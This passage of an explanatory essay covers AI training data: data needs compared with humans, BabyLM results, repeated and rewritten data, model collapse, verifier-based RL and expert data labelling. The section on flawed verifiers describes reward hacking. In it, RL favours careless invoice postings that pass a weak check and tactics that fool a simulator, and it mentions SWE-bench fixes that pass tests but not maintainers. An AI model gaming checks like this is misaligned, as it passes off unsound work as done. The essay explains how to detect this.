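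Practice still takes many attempts. According to the essay, a common RL method generates hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. At 1,000 attempts each, 1,000 tasks require a million attempts. If each attempt takes ten minutes in a simulated office, the total is 19 years of practice, which 7,000 copies of the model could finish in about a day. If each attempt takes a week in the real world, as testing a change to a restaurant's menu might, the total is about 19,000 years, and the developer would need thousands of restaurants willing to take part.

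## Comparing machine learning with human learning

Deep learning might need so much data because the skills are hard to learn, or because today's algorithms learn them inefficiently. People are the natural comparison because they learn the same skills, and researchers can roughly estimate how much they hear, read and practise while learning.

### How much more data a model gets

Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. For someone awake 16 hours a day, that comes to

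2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

by the age of 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. Patel puts the training sets of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion has therefore had 100,000 times as much text as an adult, and one trained on 200 trillion has had a million times as much. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", but that is the top of the range.

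Estimates of the human total vary too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million words by the age of 13, *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives 100 million to 1 billion by the same age, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million for a college student. Treating a word as one token, the ratios are:

| Model's training tokens | Person with 100 million | Person with 200 million | Person with 1 billion |
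|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 200,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 360,000 | 180,000 | 36,000 |
| 200 trillion | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

These ratios compare what each learner gets, which isn't the same as what it needs. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), about a 2023 contest for small language models, put the gap at only three or four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times. English hasn't become harder to learn since then. Developers have been using more data, partly because a small model with long training is cheap to run. By the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, a larger model could match the average loss of Qwen3-8B with 0.73 trillion tokens, which is about 3,700 times an adult's total instead of 180,000 times. In that case a factor of about 50 comes from wanting a cheap model, and a factor of a few thousand is left to explain. (The correction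 is probably smaller for leading models, which are larger and have fewer training tokens per parameter.)

Patel's other main comparison is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if all 16 earlier years of the teenager's life count as relevant experience. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so the estimate implies 93 million to 930 million hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, because they need a car that crashes much less often than a new driver. But it avoids one complication of the text comparison, because a self-driving system isn't also learning unrelated subjects such as chemistry and Turkish.

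### Objections to the comparison

Evolution shaped children's brains, so they don't start learning from nothing, and pretraining may be the machine equivalent of evolution. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold what a trained model holds. It takes up about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and loss functions for learning, but the brain still has to learn the equivalent of a model's parameters within a lifetime.

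The genome is too small to hold a full set of weights, but it could hold a short list of well-chosen rules that greatly reduce the data a learner needs, just as giving a program the rules of chess saves it from inferring them from games. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children hear too little to work out grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) concludes that training language models on child-sized datasets has neither confirmed nor refuted this.

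Patel's second reply is more convincing. An educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model still needs large numbers of expert examples for each new skill. If pretraining had given the model what evolution gives humans, the model should then need few examples to learn a new skill. Even if evolution did explain the whole gap, the large data requirement would still be due to the learner rather than the skill, because a better-prepared learner needs less data.

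Patel estimates that counting what people see, hear and touch would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the ratio of Qwen3's training set to a person's total falls to 360. But Patel argues that people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even fewer words than the 200 million. This shows that no single one of these senses is essential, but together they may still contribute a lot, because a blind child still handles objects and a deaf child still sees what people are talking about.

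Experiments with images haven't settled the matter. BabyLM has a track in which half of the training words come with pictures. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the track received one entry that year. The entry averaged 49.0 on language tasks, compared with 55.8 for the organisers' best model with images and 63.0 for their best text-only model. The organisers suspect that the track's design limited the models' performance. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for seeing a parent hold up a cup and name it.

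Another objection is that models are smaller than brains, and larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts leading models at around 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, models would need to grow about 20-fold to match the brain. By the original Chinchilla formula, that growth would cut the data a compute-optimal model needs by a factor of about 4.5. As the previous section showed, even an infinitely large model would not close a gap of thousands of times.

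The hardest objection to assess is that one model learns medicine, tax law and 119 languages, which no person does. If a thousandth of Qwen3's training set covered everything that one adult knows, the ratio would fall from 180,000 to 180. Nobody knows the right fraction, but researchers can instead count the examples of a single topic. Forethought points out that models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs rather than from the original paper, while a student needs a tiny fraction of that. BLOOM's trivia results in the previous section also suggest that models need many more examples than people do.

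These counts suggest that the gap exists even for individual items. But they measure how much text happened to exist, so a better test is to give a model only as much language as a child gets.

### Models trained on a child's share of language

BabyLM, a contest to train language models on limited text, has run every year since 2023. Entrants may use almost any design, but their training corpus can contain at most 10 million words in the "Strict-Small" track and 100 million in the "Strict" track. The organisers' 100-million-word corpus for 2025 contained 29 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest was British conversation. The fourth contest, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell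 and colleagues, 2026).

Early entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked. Since 2025 the rules have capped total exposure at ten times the size of the corpus. As *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains, reading a thousand-word article ten times uses ten thousand words of exposure. A child hears most sentences only once, so the models still have an advantage.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and a panel's combined judgements score 96%. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, who entered the contest, report the 2026 results below in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). The GPT-BERT results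 come from Bazin and colleagues.

| Model | BLiMP, 10 million words | BLiMP, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, the organisers' 2026 baseline | 65.2% | 74.7% |
| Best grammar scores of Brasoveanu and colleagues, 2026 | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 81% | 86% |

The older GPT-BERT scores are higher partly because the rules then allowed unlimited repetition of the training text. GPT-BERT's developers also mixed in other text, including Cosmopedia, a collection written by a language model that was itself trained on far more text than a child encounters. The model also learned partly by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, and models trained this way do better on these tests than models that only predict the next word.

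The amount of text a child gets is therefore enough to learn much of English grammar, which supports the objection about the number of subjects. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-160M, a small open model, reached 74.4% on BLiMP after about 300 billion tokens, and treats this as the amount of data needed for grammatical competence. But the smaller GPT-2 baseline scored about the same with 100 million words, roughly 1/2,300 as much distinct text, so Pythia can't have needed most of its data for grammar. It presumably learned about other subjects from the rest, or learned very little from it.

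The remaining errors are more common in some tasks, such as forming questions. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first in the sentence. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on under 100 million words hardly beat chance on forming questions, and that going from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. By about age five, when they have heard some 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do.

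Scores are much lower outside grammar. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge where guessing scores 50%, the best 100-million-word model on the 2026 leaderboard when Brasoveanu and colleagues wrote was their own, which scored 59.5%. The same model scored 20.9% on a task that requires keeping track of what is in several boxes, about what guessing would score with the five options the organisers introduced in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues describe a test of conversational rules on which every model did worse than children, especially in judging how much information a remark should contain.

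Small models also seem to learn in a different way from children. Bazin and colleagues found that models scored about the same on BLiMP whether they had trained on conversations with children or on Wikipedia. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, found a difference in how learning speeds up. The study used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In its model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to

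(age)<sup>κ</sup>

If κ is 1, an hour of listening counts for the same amount at every age. Frank's estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550 if κ is 10.6, compared with 2 if κ is 1. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of conversations with children, a comparable measure stayed close to 1.

In Frank's example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Part of the speed-up probably comes from better memory and faster processing as the brain matures, and part from using known words to work out new ones. Parents reported only what children said, so better control of speech could also explain some of the speed-up. These models had no equivalent of a maturing brain, but larger language models develop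 something like the ability to learn faster by using what they already know.

### Learning from a few examples in the prompt

Given a few worked examples in its prompt, a trained model can often do the next one without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it can be as sample-efficient as a person if you count only the examples in the prompt. For example, a model that sees three reconciled invoices in an unfamiliar format may handle the fourth correctly.

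However, models need a lot of pretraining to gain this ability. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues wanted to save compute by testing BabyLM models with prompts instead of fine-tuning them for each task, but found that the small training sets didn't produce robust in-context learning. They cite earlier research on "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. These form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 12 to 25 times what an adult has heard and read. Frank likewise notes that in-context learning typically needs far more data than children receive, though training designed to teach quick learning might produce it with less.

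In-context learning is the strongest support for the evolution objection. If pretraining builds a quick learner, then the fair comparison is between a person's practice at a new task and the examples in a prompt. By that measure, the gap between people and models in how much data they need is small, and may be zero, for tasks that resemble something in pretraining.

For many other tasks, a few examples in a prompt are evidently not enough, since developers still pay for expert demonstrations and practice environments skill by skill. Reed cites the company Mechanize, which says each of its RL environments takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single failure in a leading model. Forethought expects a model to struggle with a new research technique if it has only a handful of write-ups to learn from, and lists more flexible and longer-lasting in-context learning among the possible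 remedies. A model also loses what it learned from a prompt when the session ends, unless some other system saves it, whereas a human worker remembers what they learned from one day to the next.

### Whether sample efficiency has improved

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Developers can save compute by using more data, as the comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher showed, so this fall is not by itself evidence that models are learning from less data.

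Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms account for most of the saving. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are fairly similar. One explanation is that a few changes matter more at larger scales. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a Transformer was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older kind of network at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A very long extrapolation, to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, gives a total gain of over 20,000 times, most of it from the Transformer and from Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and data.

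The other explanation is better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few algorithmic improvements have had a large effect, and that the main one, RL with automatically checked answers, depends on the right datasets. Epoch AI finds this plausible but not conclusive, since some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found rapid gains. Reed also doubts that the industry has much of a track record of improving sample efficiency, but bases this on Epoch AI and Millidge, so it isn't independent evidence.

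*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on Patel's website, describes a more direct test. The team took representative public model recipes (the design of the network and the method of training it) and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of them. They then measured how much compute each combination needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

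The test measured compute, but under the Chinchilla rule the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a 3.7-fold saving in compute is roughly a saving in tokens of

√3.7 ≈ 1.9 times

over six years. Better text would save another factor of about 3.5, but that comes from giving the learner better examples. Neither is much beside a gap of thousands. The experiment probably understates progress in model design, because its largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 170,000 times fewer than Qwen3-8B. Many innovations since 2019 were meant to keep much larger runs stable. The gains from careful filtering may also be smaller for large models, and the experiment left out RL and synthetic data altogether.

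BabyLM gives stronger evidence of improvement, because it fixes the amount of data. For the 2025 contest, the organisers trained GPT-2 and versions of GPT-BERT for ten passes over their own corpora. The best GPT-BERT averaged 57.3 on language tasks with 10 million words, while GPT-2 averaged 55.4 with 100 million. A newer design and training objective therefore did slightly better with a tenth of the data. However, the organisers call their GPT-2 training naive, and better tuning might have narrowed the difference. Progress since GPT-BERT is less clear, as the winner of the 2025 Strict track on language tasks averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 of the best GPT-BERT baseline.

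Gains at this scale also may not carry over to larger models. Brasoveanu and colleagues used a design that handles the relations between words separately from the words themselves. Trained on 10 million words, it beat a standard Transformer by about 2.5 percentage points on BLiMP. In earlier work by the design's inventors, it predicted web text only modestly better at 350 million parameters, and the improvement shrank as the models grew.

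## Reusing data and generating new data by machine

A developer who runs short of human text can train on the same text again, have a model rewrite it, or have a model attempt tasks and learn from the attempts that succeed. Repeating text requires only compute, rewriting it also requires a second model, and learning from attempts requires tasks and a verifier for each kind of work. None of these methods requires new recordings of people, but they address different shortages.

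### Several passes over the same text

Early large language models mostly saw each document once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out what further passes are worth. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

*D*′ = *U* × [1 + *h* × (1 − e<sup>−*R*/*h*</sup>)]

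*U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *h* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times, however many passes are made. Epoch AI caps the gain from repetition at five, which corresponds to between five and six passes. In one of the larger tests, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

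Too many passes over the same text can make a model worse, although this formula implies that extra passes never do harm. The model memorises the text, so its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than the single pass.

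They also measured the value of repetition by training matching models on fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After that, its value depended on how much text the model had for its size. With 5 training tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens in an eight-pass run had zero or negative value on average. With 300 tokens per parameter, they were still worth about 0.65 fresh tokens each. When models of different sizes all got the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion, because larger models memorise faster.

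This suggests that Epoch AI's allowance for repetition is roughly right. If a model with a trillion parameters makes four passes over the estimated 75 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, it trains on 300 tokens per parameter, and each repeated token should be worth between 0.65 and 0.9 of a fresh one. The four passes would then be worth 220 to 280 trillion fresh tokens, slightly less than Epoch AI's 300 trillion. However, this is an enormous extrapolation, because the largest model in this part of the experiment had only 361 million parameters.

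Qin and colleagues concluded the opposite, that repeated tokens lose value as the amount of text per parameter grows. They inferred that value from a formula fitted to all their runs. Chai and Xiong tried the same kind of inference on their own runs and found no consistent trend, because small errors in the fitted loss become large errors in the inferred value. Direct measurement seems more trustworthy, but both teams used small models.

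Repeating data helps when there is too little text, but it can't supply information the text lacks. Training on an accounting textbook four times does not show a model what a clerk does. Repetition could help a lot with small languages, though. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens, roughly what one web collection has left for Basque or Slovenian after filtering. The best models used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the usual single-pass recipe, and cut the loss by more than half. They took about 7,000 times the compute, but the usual recipe calls for a tiny model. The total was only around 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than 1/50,000 of what it took to train Qwen3-8B.

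### Spending more compute on the same text

Several teams have tried to delay memorisation, because it limits how much repeating text helps. In the 2025 experiments with 200 million tokens described earlier, Kim and colleagues mostly used weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. The best single model then matched the loss that the standard recipe would reach with 2.1 times as much text.

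They saved more data by ensembling, which means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. The models learn somewhat different patterns from the same text, so averaging cancels some of their individual mistakes. Using five models with 1.4 billion parameters each was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data. The headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

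An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as one model, but a single model can be trained to keep much of the gain. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight small models generate text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

In a more practical test, they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, which is probably too generous because the 73-billion-token run used another team's settings. With 4 billion tokens, changing only the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment) raised the average from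 30.6% to 34.5%.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. Its method gets many models out of a few long training runs. During each run, the size of the adjustments to the model repeatedly rises and falls, and the software saves a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy learns from the text and from the previous copy's predictions, and a small held-out dataset is used to set each copy's weight in the final average. With 100 million tokens, the method was equivalent to having about 12.9 times as much data. An ordinary ensemble of eight models already reached about 10 times, so the new method accounts only for the increase from there to 12.9.

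Xu and colleagues added a second training task in which the model predicts the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. Even with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. In the most striking benchmark result, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 45% to 55%, which is only 5 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

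| Method | Model size | Distinct tokens | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 2.1 times |
| Weight decay and five models, Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion each | 200 million | 3.75 times |
| Many saved copies, Mandal and colleagues | 1.8 billion each | 100 million | 12.9 times |
| Hidden tokens, Xu and colleagues | up to 1.4 billion | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 times |

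These data savings can't be multiplied together, because their baselines differ and the methods all address the same problem. Even a 13-fold saving would close little of the gap between models and people, since models use thousands of times more data. Kim and colleagues found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but Qwen3's training set is over 20,000 times larger.

Even with unlimited compute, time could become a constraint if the calculation has a deadline. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches delay memorisation, probably because they make each adjustment noisier. Smaller batches, reshuffling documents into new sequences on each pass, and a change to how the model stores its vocabulary together raised the useful number of passes over a billion tokens from 8 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But smaller batches require more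 steps, which must run one after another. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens, Min's extrapolation gives 214 passes and 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, that would take 22.6 years, and more chips would shorten it only to a point. Min presents this as an illustration, since the measurements stop at 1.5 billion parameters.

### Having a model rewrite the text

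A developer can show a model four versions of a page instead of repeating the same page four times. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) systematically compared instructions, rewriting models and source texts, and used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Each rewrite turns a web page into a tutorial, a table, a list of questions and answers, or a mathematical explanation. The facts stay roughly the same, but the new wording makes it harder for the model to rely on memorising strings of words.

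Rewriting is fairly cheap. The rewriting model makes one pass to read the original and another to write the new version. With a rewriter as large as the model in training, rewriting all the text would add four operations to the usual six, or two thirds. Smaller rewriters cost much less. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained a model with 22 billion parameters on a mixture that was 32% rewritten text, from a rewriter with 1.7 billion. The added cost was

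(4 × 1.7 × 0.32) ÷ (6 × 22) ≈ 1.6%

The measured savings in data are modest. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 rewrites of each document. This had the same effect as training on 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain had nearly levelled off at 32 rewrites. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64. The best method raised it to 1.80 by splitting each document into pieces and inserting machine-written reasoning that might lead from one piece to the next.

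The gains also level off when synthetic data is used to teach a model the contents of particular documents. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) tested four existing recipes with up to 700 million synthetic tokens, and all four plateaued. For synthetic questions and answers, replacing the 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one improved the result by only 0.1% at 88 million tokens.

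Much of the benefit of training with rewritten text may come from what the rewriting model already knows. Roberts and colleagues compared a 22-billion-parameter model trained with rewrites to one trained only on natural text, testing both on 16 kinds of text. A third of the average improvement came from one of the 16, a collection of code in 100 programming languages, and the rewriter had trained on far more code than the natural text contained. On C4, a general web collection, the rewrites made almost no difference. Still, the 22-billion-parameter model predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text better than its rewriter did, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, so a model trained with rewrites can surpass its rewriter.

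To test rewriting without such help, Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter from scratch on the same 5 billion tokens that the final model would get. They taught it the format with only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. A mixture with these rewrites still beat the best run on natural text alone at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew. Rewriting therefore extracts something from a text that repeated training on the original misses.

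Researchers disagree about how well this works for large models. Qin and colleagues' formula implies that paraphrasing stops helping at around 7 billion parameters, while Roberts and colleagues offer their 22-billion-parameter model as a counterexample. It is not a clean counterexample because the model had plenty of natural text and a rewriter with outside knowledge. The cleaner experiment only tested models up to 3 billion parameters.

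Rewriting text produces more training data, and better data when it turns a rambling page into a clear explanation. It adds a missing skill only if the rewriter already has that skill. Inserting reasoning comes closest to filling such gaps because it supplies steps that the author left out, but those steps are the rewriter's guess. A model that has never seen how a nurse decides to check on a patient again can write a plausible account of it, and the next model will learn from that account as if it were a record of a real decision.

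### When models learn from their own output

Training on generated text can also make models worse over successive generations, which researchers call model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 10,000 describes some unusual repair, and a model that has learned these proportions perfectly generates 10,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the repair is

(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 37%

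If that happens, a model trained only on the generated text can't learn about the repair, and neither can any later model in the chain. When each model trains only on its predecessor's output, about 73% of such topics are gone by the fifth generation. Real models also make errors and overuse common phrasings, so the loss could be faster. This loss is a problem for general competence because examples of rarely recorded skills are already scarce.

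The usual remedy is to keep the human text in the mixture. If every generation also trains on the original documents, the one that mentions the repair is always in the training data. In a 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues used a model with 300 million parameters to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of generated and real text. The new model did better than the first, its teacher, and matched the loss they had predicted for an infinitely large single model. The teacher had no information that wasn't in the original text. They suggest that the new model improves because it acts as an ensemble of two, combining what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from a different random start.

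This is good evidence that generated text need not cause collapse, but it covers only one generation of small models. With rewritten text, too, keeping real data works better than replacing it. Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which Roberts and colleagues cite, and got the best results with about 30% rewritten text. Rewritten text alone did worse than natural text. The exception in Roberts and colleagues' own experiments was mathematics and code, where rewrites alone did best, presumably because the rewriter could supply more knowledge of these subjects than the web pages contained.

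Mixing in human text preserves what people have recorded but can't add anything they haven't. Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the standard of the best data developers can get from human experts and what they have built. Filtering and rewriting bring data closer to that ceiling. To exceed it, someone has to produce work better than any on record and be able to tell that it is better.

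### Attempts scored by a verifier

RL can do this, because the model produces new attempts and the verifier identifies the good ones. Take the earlier task of posting only the matching supplier invoices out of six. In a common version of RL, one training step works like this:

1. The model attempts the task eight times. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives 1 to the two attempts that post exactly the right invoices and 0 to the other six. The group's average is 0.25.
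3. Subtracting the average gives each successful attempt +0.75 and each failed one −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

Comparing each attempt with the group's average, rather than zero, makes a success count for more on a hard task than on an easy one. If seven of the eight attempts had passed, each success would have got only +0.125.

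This also explains why the model must already succeed sometimes. If all eight attempts fail, each scores exactly the average, every number in the third step is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. If the model passes with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

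| Chance of passing | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Larger groups help when successes are rare, but they take more computing, and no practical group is large enough for a task that the model passes once in a billion attempts. Developers can train on demonstrations first, start with easier tasks, or give partial credit. With partial credit, an attempt that finds two of the three errors in a set of accounts scores higher than one that finds none, so the model can learn before it ever passes.

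RL relieves a shortage of high-quality data, and it can also fill the gap where nobody has recorded the steps of a task. The model can find its own steps if it starts with some chance of success. But people still have to build most of the tasks and verifiers.

### Beyond the human record

AlphaZero started from random play, but it met the rule that a learner must already succeed sometimes because it played against itself. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so it won some games even as a beginner, and the opposition got harder as it improved. It also looked ahead through possible moves before choosing one, then trained its network to predict both the move this search preferred and the result of the game. Each round of training therefore used better moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training this way made AlphaZero stronger than any human player.

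Forethought proposes something similar for AI research. A model could think for a long time to produce a demonstration better than its usual work, and the next model could learn to match it without thinking for as long. This works only if checking a solution is easier than finding one and longer thinking produces better work. The rules of chess determine who won, but a long argument for a bad research plan can sound more convincing than a short one.

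Mathematics is a good test because checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

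No training text contained these answers, so the human record doesn't set a hard limit on what a model can find. But unlike AlphaZero, these models began with a huge amount of human mathematics, and it is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from that and how much from practice. Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times without disturbing anyone, and a proof that passes Lean today will still be valid in ten years, neither of which holds for a skill like running a restaurant.

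### When the verifier is wrong

RL improves whatever the verifier rewards, which may not be good work. For example, the flawed invoice verifier described earlier checks only whether the model posted the matching invoices. Careful attempts examine each invoice and get everything right 40% of the time. Otherwise they leave out an invoice that should have been posted, and fail the check. Careless attempts post all six invoices, which is always wrong but always passes, so RL favors them over careful ones.

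If one attempt in ten is careless, the average score is 0.46. A careless attempt then gets +0.54, while a careful one gets −0.06 on average, so training makes the model more careless. With these invented numbers, the results would change as follows:

| Careless attempts | Average score | Attempts that are really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 36% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 90% | 94% | 4% |

A model's training score can rise because it is learning to satisfy the verifier rather than do the job. To detect this, a developer can have a person, or a stricter verifier not used in training, regularly check a sample of the model's attempts. If the training score rises while the second score stays flat or falls, this is happening. Reed's example of SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests but would not satisfy maintainers suggests that even programming has a considerable gap between passing the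 verifier and doing the job.

The verifier for the invoices is easy to fix, because the missing rule is obvious once someone looks. A verifier for letters of condolence or plans for a new school is harder to fix, because even experts may disagree about which attempt is best, and a second verifier could miss the same errors as the first.

Simulators have the same weakness. For example, a simulated supplier may give in whenever the model asks for a discount five times. A model that practises against it will learn to keep asking. Its scores in the simulator will rise, but the tactic will fail with a supplier who hangs up. Robot simulators can also mislead if they get friction or contact wrong.

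## Collecting data on work done at a computer

Office work produces many finished files but usually no record of how people made them. To capture the steps, developers can pay experts to write examples, record people while they work, or build a copy of the workplace where a model can practise. Developers have tried all three on a large scale since 2025, but none gives easy access to what happens inside ordinary companies.

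### Hiring experts to write examples

OpenAI has more than 100 former investment bankers working on a project code-named Mercury, as El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*. Applicants have a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then take a test on financial statements and a modelling test. Those who pass earn $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, meaning spreadsheets that project a company's finances, for deals such as restructurings and stock market listings. Each banker is supposed to submit one model a week. The formatting has to follow industry conventions, such as putting percentages in italics. A reviewer sends back corrections, which the banker makes before the work goes into OpenAI's systems.

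If a spreadsheet takes 10 to 20 hours, it costs $1,500 to $3,000 in pay. A hundred bankers each making one a week for 50 weeks would produce 5,000, for $7.5 to $15 million. OpenAI can easily afford that, but it would get only 5,000 examples from one small part of one profession. El Chmouri mentions prompts, finished spreadsheets and corrections, but no recording of the bankers at work in Excel. If OpenAI keeps only the files, the data will lack much of how the bankers made the spreadsheets, although the corrections show what an expert would change.

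Experts also write rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain and how many points each item is worth. A lawyer writing a rubric for a contract summary might give three points for noticing that the buyer can cancel if the company changes hands, and deduct five for an invented clause. Once an expert has written a rubric, a language model can use it to grade thousands of attempts. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes contracts of at least three months in which specialists design tasks, write the expected solutions and sometimes grade the models' answers themselves.

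Typical pay is $20 to $200 an hour, according to a *60 Minutes* report cited in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Some specialists get more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for a civil rights attorney. The work can be extremely narrow, such as converting old documents into polished Word files, a task *The data black hole at the center of AI* has seen in job listings. It estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

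The main difficulty is quality control. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, and heard that finding experts is easier than managing them. One researcher asked how to be sure that contractors weren't using language models to do the work. If they are, the developer is paying expert rates for text it could have generated itself.

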